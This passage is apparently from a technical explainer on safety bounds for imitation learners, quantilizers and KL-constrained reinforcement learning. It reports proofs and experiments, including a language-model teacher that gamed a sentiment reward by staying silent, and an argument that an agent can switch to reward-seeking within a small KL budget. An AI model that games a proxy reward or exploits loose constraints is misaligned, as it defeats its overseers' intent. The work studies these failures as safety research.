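To turn the bound into an absolute figure, the owner needs to know how much harm the human does. Carey assumes a limit on that harm, but the score doesn't include it, so someone has to look for it.

Suppose an auditor checks n of the adviser's decisions and finds that none caused serious harm. If each decision independently has a chance p of causing serious harm, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n.

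For 10,000 clean decisions, the limit is 0.03% per decision. An exact imitator has the same limit, while the limit for a 0.01-quantilizer is a hundred times higher, at 3%. Over a hundred independent decisions, the chance of at least one serious harm could be as high as 3% for the imitator and 95% for the quantilizer. To keep a 0.01-quantilizer's risk below one in a million per decision, an owner would need about 300 million clean human decisions.

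These figures assume that the decisions are independent, that they resemble the ones the agent will face, and that the auditor would notice any harm. Independence is doubtful when recklessness is a personal trait. If the 10,000 decisions came from a hundred advisers who made a hundred each, the auditor has checked only a hundred people. The 95% upper limit on the share of reckless advisers is then about 3%, and if reckless advisers do harm every time, the limit on the harm rate is also about 3%. A 0.01-quantilizer can multiply that rate by up to a hundred, which gives 300%, so the record provides no limit on its harm rate.

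A clean record is even weaker evidence about harms that are rare but very large. A harm rate of 0.03% is consistent with the 10,000 clean decisions, so if each harm would cost $1 billion, the adviser's expected cost could be $300,000 per decision, and a 0.01-quantilizer's could be $30 million. If nobody can say how large the worst harm might be, a clean record of any length puts no limit on the expected cost.

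At q = 1, the program imitates the adviser exactly. If it also has her information, the owner can know without any of these estimates that replacing her adds no risk to each decision. The absolute risk is as uncertain as before, and the total grows with the number of decisions. If the adviser makes 250 decisions a year and the program makes ten million, the program's expected number of serious harms is 40,000 times hers. At the upper limit of 0.03% per decision, that would be about 3,000 a year, compared with fewer than one every ten years for the adviser.

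## A language model that learned to stay silent: when the imitation is only approximate

An exact imitator of the factory adviser causes the same expected harm as she does. A real program has to estimate her probabilities from a finite record of her recommendations, and it will get some of them wrong. Small errors usually add little harm if the program samples from its estimated distribution, but they can add much more if it selects the highest-scoring actions from that distribution.

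### How much harm a bad copy can add

*Total variation distance* is the amount of probability that a copy has moved from some actions to others. To compute it, take the difference between the two probabilities of each action, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the total:

TV(P, b) = ½ Σ |P(a) − b(a)|

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no actions in common. Suppose an adviser recommends plan A 40% of the time and plan B 30% of the time. If a program recommends each plan 35% of the time and otherwise matches her, the distance is 0.05.

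This quantity limited the extra cost of the road planner's imperfect imitator. The limit is easy to prove when every hidden cost lies between 0 and some maximum B.

1. The imitator's expected cost minus the adviser's is Σ (P(a) − b(a))c(a).
2. Only the actions that the imitator takes more often than she does can push this sum up, and each adds at most (P(a) − b(a))B.
3. The excess probabilities on those actions add up to the total variation distance, so the extra expected cost is at most B times that distance.

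Unlike Taylor's bound, which multiplies the human's expected harm, this one adds an amount that can be just as large for a careful person as for a reckless one. If B is 1,000 and the distance is 0.1, the imitator's expected harm may exceed the human's by up to 100, even if the human's is only 1. If harm has no maximum, as in Carey's theorem about unlimited harms and benefits, no distance above zero guarantees a limit on the added harm.

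Training controls a different measure, the KL divergence from the human to the model. The penalty that Marklund and colleagues used averages over the agent's choices, but this version averages over the human's:

KL(b‖P) = Σ b(a) ln(b(a)/P(a))

KL divergence is measured in *nats* when it is calculated with natural logarithms. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats therefore allows a distance of up to √0.01, or 0.1, so expected harm can increase by at most 100 when B is 1,000.

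The extra harm comes close to 100 only if the human already does harm about half the time. For example, the human might choose an action that does 1,000 units of harm 45% of the time, and the model nearly 55%. If the human never does any harm, a KL of 0.02 means the model puts at most 1.98% of its probability on harmful actions. This limits the extra expected harm to about 20, which is still a large increase from zero.

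The KL divergences add up over many decisions. At 0.02 nats per decision, a hundred decisions come to 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then only limits the total variation distance to at most 1, which is already its maximum.

The KL is also hard to determine. A developer can measure the model's average prediction loss, but that is the KL plus the adviser's own unpredictability. Even a perfect model of her would have an average loss of about 1.31 nats. A loss of 1.33 therefore means a KL of 0.02, but only someone who already knew her probabilities could work that out.

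### Why prediction leaves room for invented actions

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. Minimizing the average loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the real distribution to the model, as *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) sets out.

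This loss penalizes a model much more for giving too little probability to things people do than for giving some to things they never do. Suppose one model of the adviser gives plan E, which she recommends 1% of the time, a probability of one in a million. A second model keeps plan E but gives 1% of its probability to a plan F that she would never recommend. Each model misplaces about one percentage point of probability, so the total variation distance is about 0.01 in both cases. But the KL divergence is 0.082 for the first model and 0.010 for the second. If a model gave plan E no probability at all, its loss would be infinite the first time she recommended it.

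For safety, the adviser's employer might well prefer the model that misses plan E. Plan E pollutes the river, so that model does less harm than the adviser does, while the model with plan F might do far more.

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) used this asymmetry to explain why neural networks trained by prediction produce sequences that never occur in their data. Minimizing the KL in the other direction, from model to human, makes a model avoid strange behavior but may cause it to ignore whole kinds of real behavior. The permissiveness of training by prediction is also useful, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies it as the mechanism that lets a model write valid sentences that nobody has written before.

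Even a small leftover probability at each step adds up over a long text. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) uses the example of a model that gives unlikely words a combined probability of 0.001 at each step. Over 256 tokens, such a model has about a 23% chance of producing at least one of them. Developers often cut off the least likely words before sampling, which works like a quantilizer whose score is the word's own probability. Cutting off the bottom 0.1% raises the probability of every other word by a factor of only 1/0.999. It removes the model's inventions, but also rare things that people really do say.

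Some direct evidence of misplaced probability comes from models trained only on prediction. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared the Pythia models with people who filled in the next word of a sentence. The models' probabilities correlated well with how often people gave each word, but models of every size put too little probability on those words and the rest on others. Some of the other words are presumably ordinary ones that a larger group of people would have produced, so not all of the probability on them is misplaced.

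### What an invented action costs

Let e be the model's probability of an invented action and C the hidden harm of that action. Plain sampling adds about eC to the expected harm. A quantilizer can raise the action's probability to e/q, so it can add as much as eC/q. When q falls to e, the agent can end up taking the action every time.

Suppose the model gives plan F a probability of one in 10,000, and plan F would cause 10,000 units of harm. An imitator that samples from the model adds 1 unit to the expected harm. A 0.01-quantilizer may add 100 units, and a 0.0001-quantilizer may add 10,000.

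Taylor's bound still holds relative to the model, but not relative to the adviser, who never recommends plan F. Combining it with the bound for approximate imitators gives a bound based on the adviser's own expected harm. If that is h, a quantilizer built on the model has an expected harm of at most (h + B × TV)/q. With h = 1, B = 1,000 and TV = 0.01, the bound is 11 for plain sampling (q = 1) and 110 at q = 0.1. The modeling error accounts for 10 of the 11 and 100 of the 110.

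Selection would favor Plan F only if it also scored well. That seems likely enough to worry about, because plans that exploit a gap in the score are often ones no sensible person would recommend.

### Staying close to the model without staying close to the human

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what earned them. Developers who train a language model this way often limit the KL divergence from the trained agent to the original predictive model, which they call the *base model*, hoping to keep the agent's behavior roughly human. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, asked whether an agent close to the model is also close to the people it learned from. (Cohen and colleagues presented the work at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.)

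KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that guarantees that two towns each within ten miles of a third are within twenty miles of each other. Suppose a trader never sends fake orders, a model of the trader sends them 1% of the time, and an agent copies the model exactly. The KL from the agent to the model is zero, and the KL from the trader to the model is about 0.01. But the KL from the agent to the trader is infinite, because the agent sometimes sends fake orders and the trader never does.

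That agent is a plain sampler, and its extra expected harm is 1% of the harm from fake orders. The damage can therefore be finite even when the KL is infinite. An infinite KL means that the trader's record no longer caps the agent's density ratios.

Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator. The imitator gives every computer program that might have produced the human's actions a starting weight, which halves with every extra bit of length. It then shifts weight toward the programs that predicted the recorded actions well, and takes the weighted average of all the programs' predictions as its own. This method is called *Solomonoff induction*, and no real computer can carry it out in full.

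The theorem is that when something simple happens for the first time, an agent can start collecting nearly the maximum reward while keeping a small KL divergence from the imitator. This is true no matter how safe the human was.

1. Take any program that predicts the human. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until the new event happens, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the highest reward.
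2. The variant is only a little longer. It needs a description of the event, a description of the goal, a number that fixes the level of reward to aim for, and some fixed code. Call the extra length Δ bits.
3. The variant therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
4. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of human data can change the ratio of their weights.
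5. Every program has a variant like this. When the event happens, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict reward-seeking. A reward-seeking agent's density ratio relative to the imitator is then at most 2^Δ on any course of action, and its KL divergence is at most Δ bits.

If Δ is 20, that share is about one in a million and the KL is at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats. This limit applies to the total KL from seeking reward, however long the agent goes on doing so. The agent can also save its KL allowance for this by imitating the human until a suitable event occurs.

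More human data hardly helps. As the record grows, the simplest event that has never happened needs a longer description, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Even reaching a particular time step counts as a new event, and some steps far in the future, such as the trillionth, have very short descriptions.

The theorem is about KL limits, but step 5 also applies to quantilizers. An agent whose density ratio never exceeds 2^20 satisfies Taylor's cap for a q of about one in a million. A quantilizer over whole courses of action with that q gets the most reward the cap allows, so it would get at least as much as the agent. If nearly maximal reward requires something terrible, Taylor's guarantee relative to the imitator would still hold but would be of little use. At q = 1, by contrast, the one-in-a-million share of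 weight stays at one in a million.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL would be worse. Total variation is a good measure of the damage from accidental errors, but limiting it is a poor way to restrain an agent that is looking for loopholes. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize its expected reward, even when its base is a perfect copy of the human. With a limit of 0.1, the agent could move a tenth of its probability onto the most profitable trade, even if the trader would never make it. Under a KL limit, an action that is impossible for the base stays impossible for the agent.

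How much of this carries over to real neural networks is unclear, since they only loosely resemble Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues concede that the algorithm is unrealistic, but argue that a failure in such careful reasoning should worry people who build increasingly careful systems. (Their proposed repair is an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.)

### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. They started with Mixtral, a model from Mistral that had been trained only to predict text. A copy of Mixtral without the additional training wrote the student's lines. After each reply from the student, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation, or *episode*, ended at 256 tokens.

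A teacher whose students sound happy is plausibly a good one, at least among the teachers that Mixtral would normally write. But nobody would want a teacher to make students sound happy whatever the consequences, so a rating of how happy they sound is a typical proxy utility.

The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole episode, either 10 or 20 nats. Developers more often apply a constant penalty for each token, but Cohen and colleagues couldn't get that to work. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty had no effect, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built the limit into the network.

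A KL divergence limit of 10 nats is loose. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), picking the best of n samples produces a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, so an agent could pick the best of nearly 60,000 conversations and stay within 10 nats. The same limit sounds strict when it is spread over 256 tokens, because it allows only about 0.04 nats per token.

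The teacher learned to leave its line empty. The student tended to reply with an empty line too, which the rating program scored as neutral, or 0.5. Empty lines use very few tokens, so the pair could exchange many of them and collect half a point each time. The agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more.

An empty line is unlikely at first, so most of the budget the agent uses goes to the first few. After that, Mixtral predicts more silence, and the agent can continue it using almost none of its budget. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agents to guarantee empty replies or change the spacing, but they used nearly all of it trying to establish the pattern and had moderate success.

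This fits the proof, in which the agent uses KL budget only once, to switch to a simple behavior. It also explains why longer episodes did not make empty lines rarer. When Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budget, the average KL per token halved, but empty lines were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A developer who monitors only the KL per token could easily miss the switch.

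Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others. They then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Which teacher was better | Which was more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agents | Base model, 84.7% of the time | Base model, 71.0% |
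| Base model against 20-nat agents | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

The base model, which was the plain sampler here, was clearly the better teacher. It had the same flawed knowledge of teachers as the agents, since they shared the same network, but it seldom fell silent by chance and was not rewarded for doing so. The agents searched for behavior that the rating program scored highly and found silence, to which Mixtral had assigned too much probability.

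Cohen and colleagues argue that Mixtral overestimates how often teachers stay silent like this. An agent that always stays silent can be within 10 nats of Mixtral only if Mixtral gives that silence a probability of at least 1/e^10, or about one in 22,000. They doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." That seems right, but it is a guess. The 10-nat agents also didn't always stay silent, so one in 22,000 is only a rough guide to Mixtral's probability.

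Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves part of their theory untested. Their theorem relies on the idea that strategies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe. Silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward, and the result was bad rather than catastrophic.

These agents were not quantilizers either. They were trained by reinforcement learning with a limit on average KL divergence, which does not cap any single density ratio. If silent conversations had a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the base model, a 0.1-quantilizer would produce them with a probability of at most 1 in 2,200. A quantilizer would need a q of about 1/22,000 to produce them every time. So although the experiment is good evidence that strong selection exploits a model's errors, it is weak evidence against mild quantilizing, such as with q = 0.1.

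### Testing a copy against the human

Taylor's guarantee covers every possible non-negative cost function. When Taylor first posted the result online in 2015, a commenter objected that this is too much to train for, because nobody can search through every cost function and the true one isn't available to train on. The commenter suggested covering only cost functions that a program could compute efficiently and learn. A developer could then train two systems side by side, one that chooses actions and one that looks for a cost function on which those actions do worse than the human's.

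A reply proposed doing this as a betting game. One system acts, and a second bets that the action came from the AI rather than the human, at odds that depend on q. If the second system can't make money, then no learnable test can detect the first exceeding its cap.

At q = 1, the game is to tell the imitator from the human. Suppose a tester sees one action, which is equally likely to have come from either. The best possible tester is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, or 55% of the time if the total variation distance TV is 0.1. Suppose also that the best tester anyone can train is right only 50.5% of the time. Any cost function c with values between 0 and B can be turned into a tester that sees action a and answers "imitator" with probability c(a)/B. This tester is right with probability ½ + (extra expected cost)/(2B), where the extra is the imitator's expected cost minus the human's. With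 B = 1,000, the extra expected cost is therefore at most 10 for every cost function that a trainable tester could compute.

This guarantee is weaker than Taylor's, but a developer can check it. It also helps with invented actions if the tester examines the agent after selection. If the model gives plan F a probability of one in 10,000, knowing about the plan barely helps the tester tell the model from the adviser. But once a quantilizer recommends plan F every day, the tester can easily see the difference.

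The approach can't cover harm that no tester can be trained to recognize. A plan might contain a flaw that takes twenty years to appear, and until then it may look just like the adviser's usual work. People worry about powerful systems largely because of harms like this, so the limitation is important. It is also unclear how well such training would work at small values of q, where drawing enough samples to find the top fraction takes too much computation. In a more recent discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, a participant still called how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

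### How closely current models match people

To apply the bound for approximate imitators to a language model, a developer needs to know how much the model's choices differ from people's. Several recent benchmarks measure something close to this.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 collections of multiple-choice questions with known frequencies of human answers. A model scores 100 if it reproduces those frequencies exactly and 0 if it is as far from them, in total variation distance, as a uniform guess. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. If a uniform guess is 0.3 away from the human frequencies, that score corresponds to a distance of about 0.18. With B = 1,000, the bound would then allow up to about 180 of extra expected harm. Models predicted people's choices in gambles and moral dilemmas less well than their stated opinions, which is a drawback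 for anyone who wants to imitate decisions.

Newer models match people more closely. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released up to April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the best models scored 0.10 on the text experiments, while two random halves of the human participants scored 0.05 against each other. On the video experiments, the figures were 0.25 and 0.07.

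These scores flatter the models as imitators, though. Wu and colleagues asked each model to write down the percentages it expected, and Hu and colleagues did the same with every model that had had further training. A model may know that 30% of people would refuse an offer and still accept it every time. When Wu and colleagues instead ran the models repeatedly and recorded the answers, GPT-5.2 showed 72% as much variation as people did, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 10%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median distance on text experiments rose from 0.11 to 0.29. (Ten runs per question give only a rough estimate of a model's frequencies, which accounts for some of that increase.)

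People also differ from one another. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the total variation distance between GPT-5's labels for speeches and human labels was 0.57, compared with 0.45 between two groups of humans. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking separately for answers that a model never gives and for its treatment of rare ones, because a single overall distance can hide both. Both matter a great deal for a safety bound, and a benchmark built from a few hundred people's answers can't show whether a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to something that no person would do.

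Training a model directly on the frequencies of human answers helps, but how much depends on the task. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small model this way, and it came fairly close to the human answers on new multiple-choice questions about politics. On open-ended questions from a game show, the average total variation distance was still 0.67, and for a fifth of the new questions the model produced none of the answers people had given.

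After the prediction stage, most developers instead train models on examples of good answers and reward the responses that people or automated checks prefer. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with versions trained this way. In games of several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. The further-trained versions predicted choices better in one-shot games and lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this training favors the behavior people approve of, which predicts simple choices well but not bluffing or retaliation.

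The leading language models have all been trained further with reinforcement learning, so the result for q = 1 does not describe them. In theory, an agent that maximizes reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model takes each action with probability proportional to b(a) × exp(r(a)/β), where b is now the base model's distribution and r is the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the agent's density ratio to the base model can be as high as e^10, or about 22,000. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 has the same cap, but here the cap is relative to a model that only approximates people.

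## An imitator that asks for help: recovering a bound while still learning

A model trained to predict people can give too much probability to things they rarely do, as Mixtral apparently did with the silent teacher. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to decide.

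### The procedure

The program starts with a list of possible models of the human, each with a starting weight, and the weights add up to 1. At every decision it takes four steps.

1. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it.
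3. Draw an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the human decides.
4. If the human decided, multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to her choice, then rescale the weights. The program's own choices are no evidence about her, so they change nothing.

Suppose the program has two models of a trader, with equal weights, and α is 0.01, so it keeps both.

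| | Index fund | Borrowing | Fake orders | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Second model | 60% | 35% | 5% | |
| Program's own choices | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Final result, if the first model is true | 67% | 33% | 0% | |
| Final result, if the second model is true | 66% | 33.5% | 0.5% | |

An ordinary predictor that averaged the two models would send fake orders 2.5% of the time, even if the trader never does. The asking imitator never sends them on its own. If the first model is true, the program makes an average of 75 requests over about 750 decisions before the second model's weight falls below 1%. It then has only one model left, so it stops asking and becomes an exact imitator.

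### A bound in one direction

If the true model is in the kept set, the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to an action can't be higher than the human's own probability of taking it. So the program never takes an action by itself more often than she would.

An ordinary agent can meet Taylor's cap at q = 1 only by matching the human exactly. The asking imitator's own probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so it can stay under the cap without knowing the cap exactly.

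The decisions it hands over also count. Write m(a) for the program's own probability of action a, b(a) for the human's, and θ for the probability of asking. The total probability of the action is then

P(a) = m(a) + θb(a) ≤ b(a) + θb(a) = (1 + θ)b(a).

The density ratio is therefore at most 1 + θ, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/(1 + θ). In the example, θ is 10%, so the expected harm of one decision is at most 1.1 times the trader's. Borrowing reaches this cap when the first model is true, because the total probability of borrowing is then 33%, compared with the trader's 30%. The program chooses borrowing on its own with the full 30% probability, and the trader chooses it 30% of the time when asked, which adds the other 3 percentage points.

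The lowest probabilities are also a safer base for an agent that selects actions it ranks highly. In their later paper on the silent teacher, Cohen and colleagues proved that a KL limit relative to this imitator also holds relative to the human, as long as the true model stays in the kept set. The same reasoning works for density ratios. Suppose a 0.5-quantilizer ranks fake orders first and borrowing second. If its base is the average of the two models, it sends fake orders 5% of the time. If each action's probability is instead capped at twice the lowest that either model gives it, the quantilizer borrows 60% of the time, buys the index fund 40% of the time and never sends fake orders.

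### How the requests add up

Over many decisions, the cap on a whole sequence is the product of the factors 1 + θ. If the program asked 10% of the time on each of a hundred decisions, the cap would be 1.1^100, or about 13,800. A hundred loans in a row, already extremely unlikely for the trader, could then be up to about 13,800 times as likely. Quantilizers have the same compounding, and here it ends only if the program stops asking or asks less and less.

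Cohen and colleagues prove that it does ask less over time. If A is the number of available actions and w is the true model's starting weight, the expected sum of θ³ over all future decisions is at most

s = A(24/w + 12)/α³.

If the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, the probability must approach zero, though perhaps slowly. If it were 1/√k on decision k, the cubes would add up to no more than about 2.6 however long the program ran. The program would still ask for help about 200 times in the first 10,000 decisions and about 2,000 times in the first million.

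In general, the expected number of requests in t decisions is at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3). (The outline of the proof gives this growth as t², but the proof itself uses the smaller figure.) Since this can grow forever, the paper's Theorem 5, on unlikely events, doesn't promise any fixed multiple of the human's risk. Let p be the probability of some event within t decisions if the human makes them all. Let P be the probability that it happens with the program in charge and the true model in the kept set throughout. With x = t²s/(27p), the theorem states that

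P ≤ t²s / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³.

This limit falls toward zero as p does, but only about as fast as 1 divided by the cube of a logarithm. In the two-model example, s is 180 million, and the theorem guarantees that an event has at most a 1% chance in a hundred decisions only if the trader's own chance is below about one in 10^24,500. The product of the factors 1 + θ gives a much tighter bound here. An event that has a one-in-a-million chance with the trader has at most a 1.4% chance with the program, even if the program asks 10% of the time throughout.

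The theorem is much too loose to certify anything in practice. In the example, the expected sum of cubes is about 0.75 if the first model is true, far below the bound of 180 million. The theorem still shows that a limit exists without any cap on how bad the event may be or a fresh start after each mistake. Cohen and colleagues describe both as firsts for imitation learning.

All of this depends on the true model staying in the kept set. It stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 98% in the example. If the trader does send fake orders 5% of the time, there is about a 1% chance that the program drops the true model before it sees her do so. With only one model left, it would never ask again or discover the mistake. A smaller α makes this less likely, but dividing α by ten multiplies s by a thousand.

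### Tasks that restart

Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the task starts over, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues summarize a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that if an imitator errs with probability ε per step in situations the human would reach, its total error over T steps is at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because one early mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations, where every later step may also go wrong. For T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the bound is 10 mistakes. Ross and Bagnell's improved training method lowers it to about Tε, or 0.1 mistakes, when mistakes are easy to recover from.

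*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this growth to the absence of the human's policy from the models the learner considers. The paper starts from the finding that ordinary next-token prediction can avoid error growth entirely when that policy is included. Otherwise, the learned model's squared distance from the human can grow in proportion to the length of the task, even when a good model was available. The paper proves that any training objective that adds up one-step losses has this problem, including those used by programs that learn by querying an expert. A method that avoids the problem exists but is impractical to compute.

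Asking can still reduce the expert effort that learning requires. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* proves that querying an expert one situation at a time can beat learning from recordings alone, if effort is counted per situation and mistakes are easy to recover from. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer another reason why methods that learn from the program's own attempts often do better in practice: the learner may see only a noisy version of the expert's behavior. Neither result addresses irreversible mistakes.

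### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested their imitator in a small simulation of a travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She answers yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. There are twelve unknown probabilities, one for each choice and client, and each has three possible values, so the program considers 3¹², or 531,441, models of her.

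A client quits once the recommendations look a hundred times more likely under some other set of tastes than under the client's own. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation of a restaurant without one.

With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the program ran for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It asked for help 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client ever quit. On most steps no client wanted anything and all the models predicted no action, so the requests are better compared with the number of recommendations, of which they amount to about 4%. After 1,000 steps of one run, the kept models gave a particular combination for the second client probabilities ranging from 11% to 44%, so the program chose it by itself only 11% of the time.

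The run shows that the method can work with far fewer requests than the theorems allow. With equal starting weights, s would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum of cubes over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. But the job was very easy to model, and the employee was certain to be on the list.

### Requests, absent models and a human on call

It is unclear how many requests a harder job would take. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a bad case in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post announcing the work. In a simplified version, the program has N equally weighted models of a perfectly consistent person, and each wrong model errs on a single, different decision. At each of those decisions, one model disagrees with the rest, so the program has to ask for help. The answer eliminates only that model, so a million models would take about a million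 requests.

Michael Cohen agreed that the number of requests can grow this fast, and said the bound he had proved was worse. But he thought this case was unrealistic, because most wrong models would be wrong early and in large groups. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining models, 20 requests would be enough for a million models.

Christiano was more worried about models that predict the human perfectly until a good moment to do damage, as the variants in the proof about Solomonoff induction do. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer requests for help, for yes-or-no decisions by a consistent human. Suppose such harmful models have a total weight of at most ε, and the true model has a weight of at least δ. The program asks only when the models' support for the two answers differs by ε or less and neither answer is ruled out. It then needs roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ requests,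 or about 110 if ε is 0.1% and δ is 0.001%. Christiano accepted the argument but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure it.

The requirement that the list include a true model of the human seems a bigger problem than the number of requests. Suppose both models of the trader gave fake orders a probability of at least 5%, while she would never send them. Because the models agreed, the program would send fake orders at least one time in twenty without asking. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a program's model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They hope that a close enough model would do, but do not prove it. They also offer no general way to choose α, which has to be well below the true model's starting weight.

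The human has to stay available too, and a program driving a car can't always wait for an answer. The theorems about whole sequences also assume that she decides the same way however often the program has asked her. That assumption is doubtful for an employee who handles one recommendation in 25, because she may become less familiar with the clients.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, suggest that no design can avoid this dependence entirely. They prove that, in general, any program either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, both the rate of asking and the shortfall relative to the mentor can approach zero if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, and if an action she treats as safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible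 Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to environments that never reset. These programs are designed to perform about as well as the mentor, not to match her probabilities.

### Approximations

Like Solomonoff induction, the ideal version of the asking imitator can't be run on any real computer. In the silent-teacher paper, Cohen and colleagues say that how to approximate the method with a practical amount of computation is an open question. A few separately trained models might replace the kept set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that those models cover every plausible account of the human.

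*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes the closest practical method to the asking imitator. Its program draws an answer from one of several models at random. In the strictest setting, it accepts the answer with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives it, divided by the average of the models' probabilities for it. Otherwise it gives no answer. The program therefore returns each answer with exactly the lowest probability any model gives it, as the asking imitator does, but never has to list all possible answers. If at least one model is safe, the risk is no higher than that model's, even if nobody knows which one it is.

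Allowing R attempts makes refusals rarer but raises the limit on risk to R times the safest model's risk. A designer who trusts more of the models can relax the rule by comparing the average of the s lowest probabilities with the overall average. Kalai and colleagues tested this version on image generation, with two ordinary sources and a third that hid a credit card number in its pictures. For 30 prompts, the program never returned a picture with a hidden number, while choosing a source at random would have returned one a third of the time. The program declined 37% of the prompts with one attempt and none with four. The test was easy because the third source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it stand out.

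Long answers are much harder, because even harmless language models may rarely assign similar probabilities to the same text. If two models overlap by 99% at each token and the program applies the lowest-probability rule token by token, it has less than a 1% chance of finishing 500 tokens without stopping. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method to track failed attempts and exclude models that look unsafe for the task. It also proves a risk threshold that the designer can control.

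The main difficulty for imitation is still choosing which models to include. Several language models trained on much the same text may all overestimate how often a teacher stays silent, in which case even the lowest of their probabilities would be too high.

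## The argument that imitators would not cause extinction: human risk in circumstances no human has faced

An exact imitator is only as dangerous as the person it copies, and there is a simple reason to think that person poses hardly any risk of human extinction. Cohen and Hutter (2025), who had both worked on the asking imitator, defend this view against six objections in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. The basic argument takes only a few lines in the preprint, which was circulating by April 2024.

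1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who gained it would then accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that gained total control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and easy to tell apart from a person.
4. A highly advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it will probably not do this.

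Cohen and Hutter conclude that the opposite result would be very surprising, and that anyone who predicts it should have to justify every step.

### One event at q = 1

The argument applies the q = 1 result to a single event, extinction. If p is the human's overall probability of causing extinction, an exact imitator's probability is also p. A learned imitator's probability is at most p + d, where d is the total variation distance between its distribution over courses of action and the human's.

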